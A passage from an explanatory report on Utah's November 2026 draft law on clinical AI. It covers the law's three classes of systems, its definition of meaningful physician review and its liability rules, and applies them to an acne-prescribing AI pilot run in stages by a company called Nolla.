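Anderson expects hospitals to face a patchwork of state rules for the next year or two. Tanner reports that 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026. Under such a patchwork, success in Utah might not help Nolla much elsewhere. If Washington adopted its policy, good results from the acne pilot wouldn't get the AI a license there, because the policy would exclude it for being software, however well it performed.

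### The draft law of November 2026

On November 24, the Office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for Utah's 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number, and the Office calls it "not set in stone". These details come from Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a newsletter article that quotes the draft.

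The draft would sort clinical AI into three classes according to what the system does before a clinician decides:

- An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but it can't act on a patient's care until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
- A directive system follows a written protocol that has won approval, and it acts before any provider has looked at the case.
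- An integrated autonomous system makes the diagnosis, gives the treatment or writes the prescription "without meaningful review".

The draft would allow directive and integrated autonomous systems, which act before a clinician does, to operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. It creates no license for software, which matches the Office's position on the main question.

It also gives the critics something they wanted, a definition of real supervision. In a meaningful review, a licensed provider judges "the specific output for the specific individual" and can change or reject it before the patient receives it. The draft names five practices that don't count:

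- reviewing only some of the cases;
- reviewing a case when the patient already has the result;
- making sure merely that the software worked or that nobody left a form unfinished;
- treating a clinician's silence as approval; and
- relying on a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case.

This is close to Public Citizen's demand that oversight be "substantive, not symbolic". The last item on the list addresses rubber-stamping, though it may be hard to enforce. The draft, as the newsletter describes it, doesn't say how many cases an hour are too many. A physician who approves 60 prescriptions in an hour has one minute for each, which may be enough for mild acne but too little for an unusual rash.

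### Nolla's three stages under the draft

| Stage | Physician review | Is the review meaningful? | Class under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand | Yes, if they have enough time and information | Assistive |
| 2 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | No, because the patient already has the prescription | Directive or integrated autonomous |
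| 3 | A physician reviews a 10% monthly sample, plus cases with an escalation or side effect | No, because it covers only a sample and usually comes too late | Integrated autonomous |

In Stage 1 the AI only proposes a prescription, so Nolla could probably run that stage without an agreement. With only 100 patients and two reviewers for each, the physicians should have enough time to review each proposal. But their approval might not count if Nolla showed them only the AI's chosen drug and a severity score, because they couldn't judge the diagnosis from those. If they also saw the photographs and the full questionnaire, it probably would.

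Stage 2 is harder to classify. Nolla's AI resembles a directive system following a written protocol because it chooses from pathways approved in advance. But it also resembles an integrated autonomous system because it diagnoses and prescribes without a review that meets the definition. The two classes overlap in the newsletter's description, since any directive system that prescribes before a provider looks at the case also prescribes without meaningful review. The full text may distinguish them more clearly. Nolla would need an agreement under either classification.

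Under this definition, none of the up to 500 patients in Stage 2 would get a meaningful review, because the AI makes the decision rather than a clinician. A physician would still check every case within a week and could stop a bad treatment early. Holding each prescription for a day so that a physician could cancel it wouldn't meet the definition either, because the draft also excludes arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless someone objects.

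Nolla might argue that a pharmacist reviews each prescription before the patient gets the drug. A pharmacist can refuse to fill the prescription, but normally can't change the treatment and won't have seen the face scan. If pharmacists count as licensed providers under the draft, this argument should fail under the draft's rule about too little information.

In Stage 3, the monthly sample fails both because it leaves out most patients and because it comes after the prescriptions have gone out. Reviews of side effects also come too late to count. The exception is a case that the AI hands to a clinician before prescribing anything, because the clinician then makes the decision and the patient gets ordinary medical care.

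Under the draft, Nolla could still run Stages 2 and 3, but only while it had an agreement, and current law limits an agreement to three years, including extensions. If the Legislature passed the draft and kept that limit, Nolla's AI could not keep prescribing by itself after October 2029, however good its results were. To allow that, the Legislature would have to create a permanent route, such as licensing.

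#### What the draft would change about liability

Under the draft, no agreement may waive malpractice liability. Nolla's current contract preserves patients' claims "except as related to the relief granted", and a company could try to use that exception against an injured patient. The new rule would rule out that argument for malpractice claims if it applied to agreements the state had already signed. If the law took effect in May 2027, as the 2026 amendments did in May 2026, Nolla would be about seven months into its pilot.

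The draft goes further for systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. It would treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. Those in control would include the developer and anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to configure, constrain or disable the system, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. This rule would largely answer Mello's question about the company's responsibility. Its literal wording might also cover the Office, which can halt a pilot, but the state's legal immunity would probably protect it.

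Clinicians would get more protection if they acted on an AI's output that turned out to be wrong. The law would presume that they had met the standard of care, unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. This presumption wouldn't protect the developer, and a patient could overturn it by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake.

Under these rules, a patient could find it harder to sue for malpractice in Stage 1 than in Stage 3. In Stage 1, the two physicians who approved the cream could rely on the presumption, and Nolla might not count as a provider, because its AI hadn't acted before they did. In Stage 3, the patient could sue Nolla as she would sue a doctor. The difference is partly defensible, because a patient in Stage 1 is less likely to receive a bad prescription. She could also still bring an ordinary claim against the company.

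Much would depend on what a jury thinks a careful physician should have noticed. The newsletter describes an experiment in which people judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had used AI to help read a brain scan. About 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Acne cases differ from brain scans, but the result suggests that Nolla's reviewers would be wise to examine the photographs and choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.
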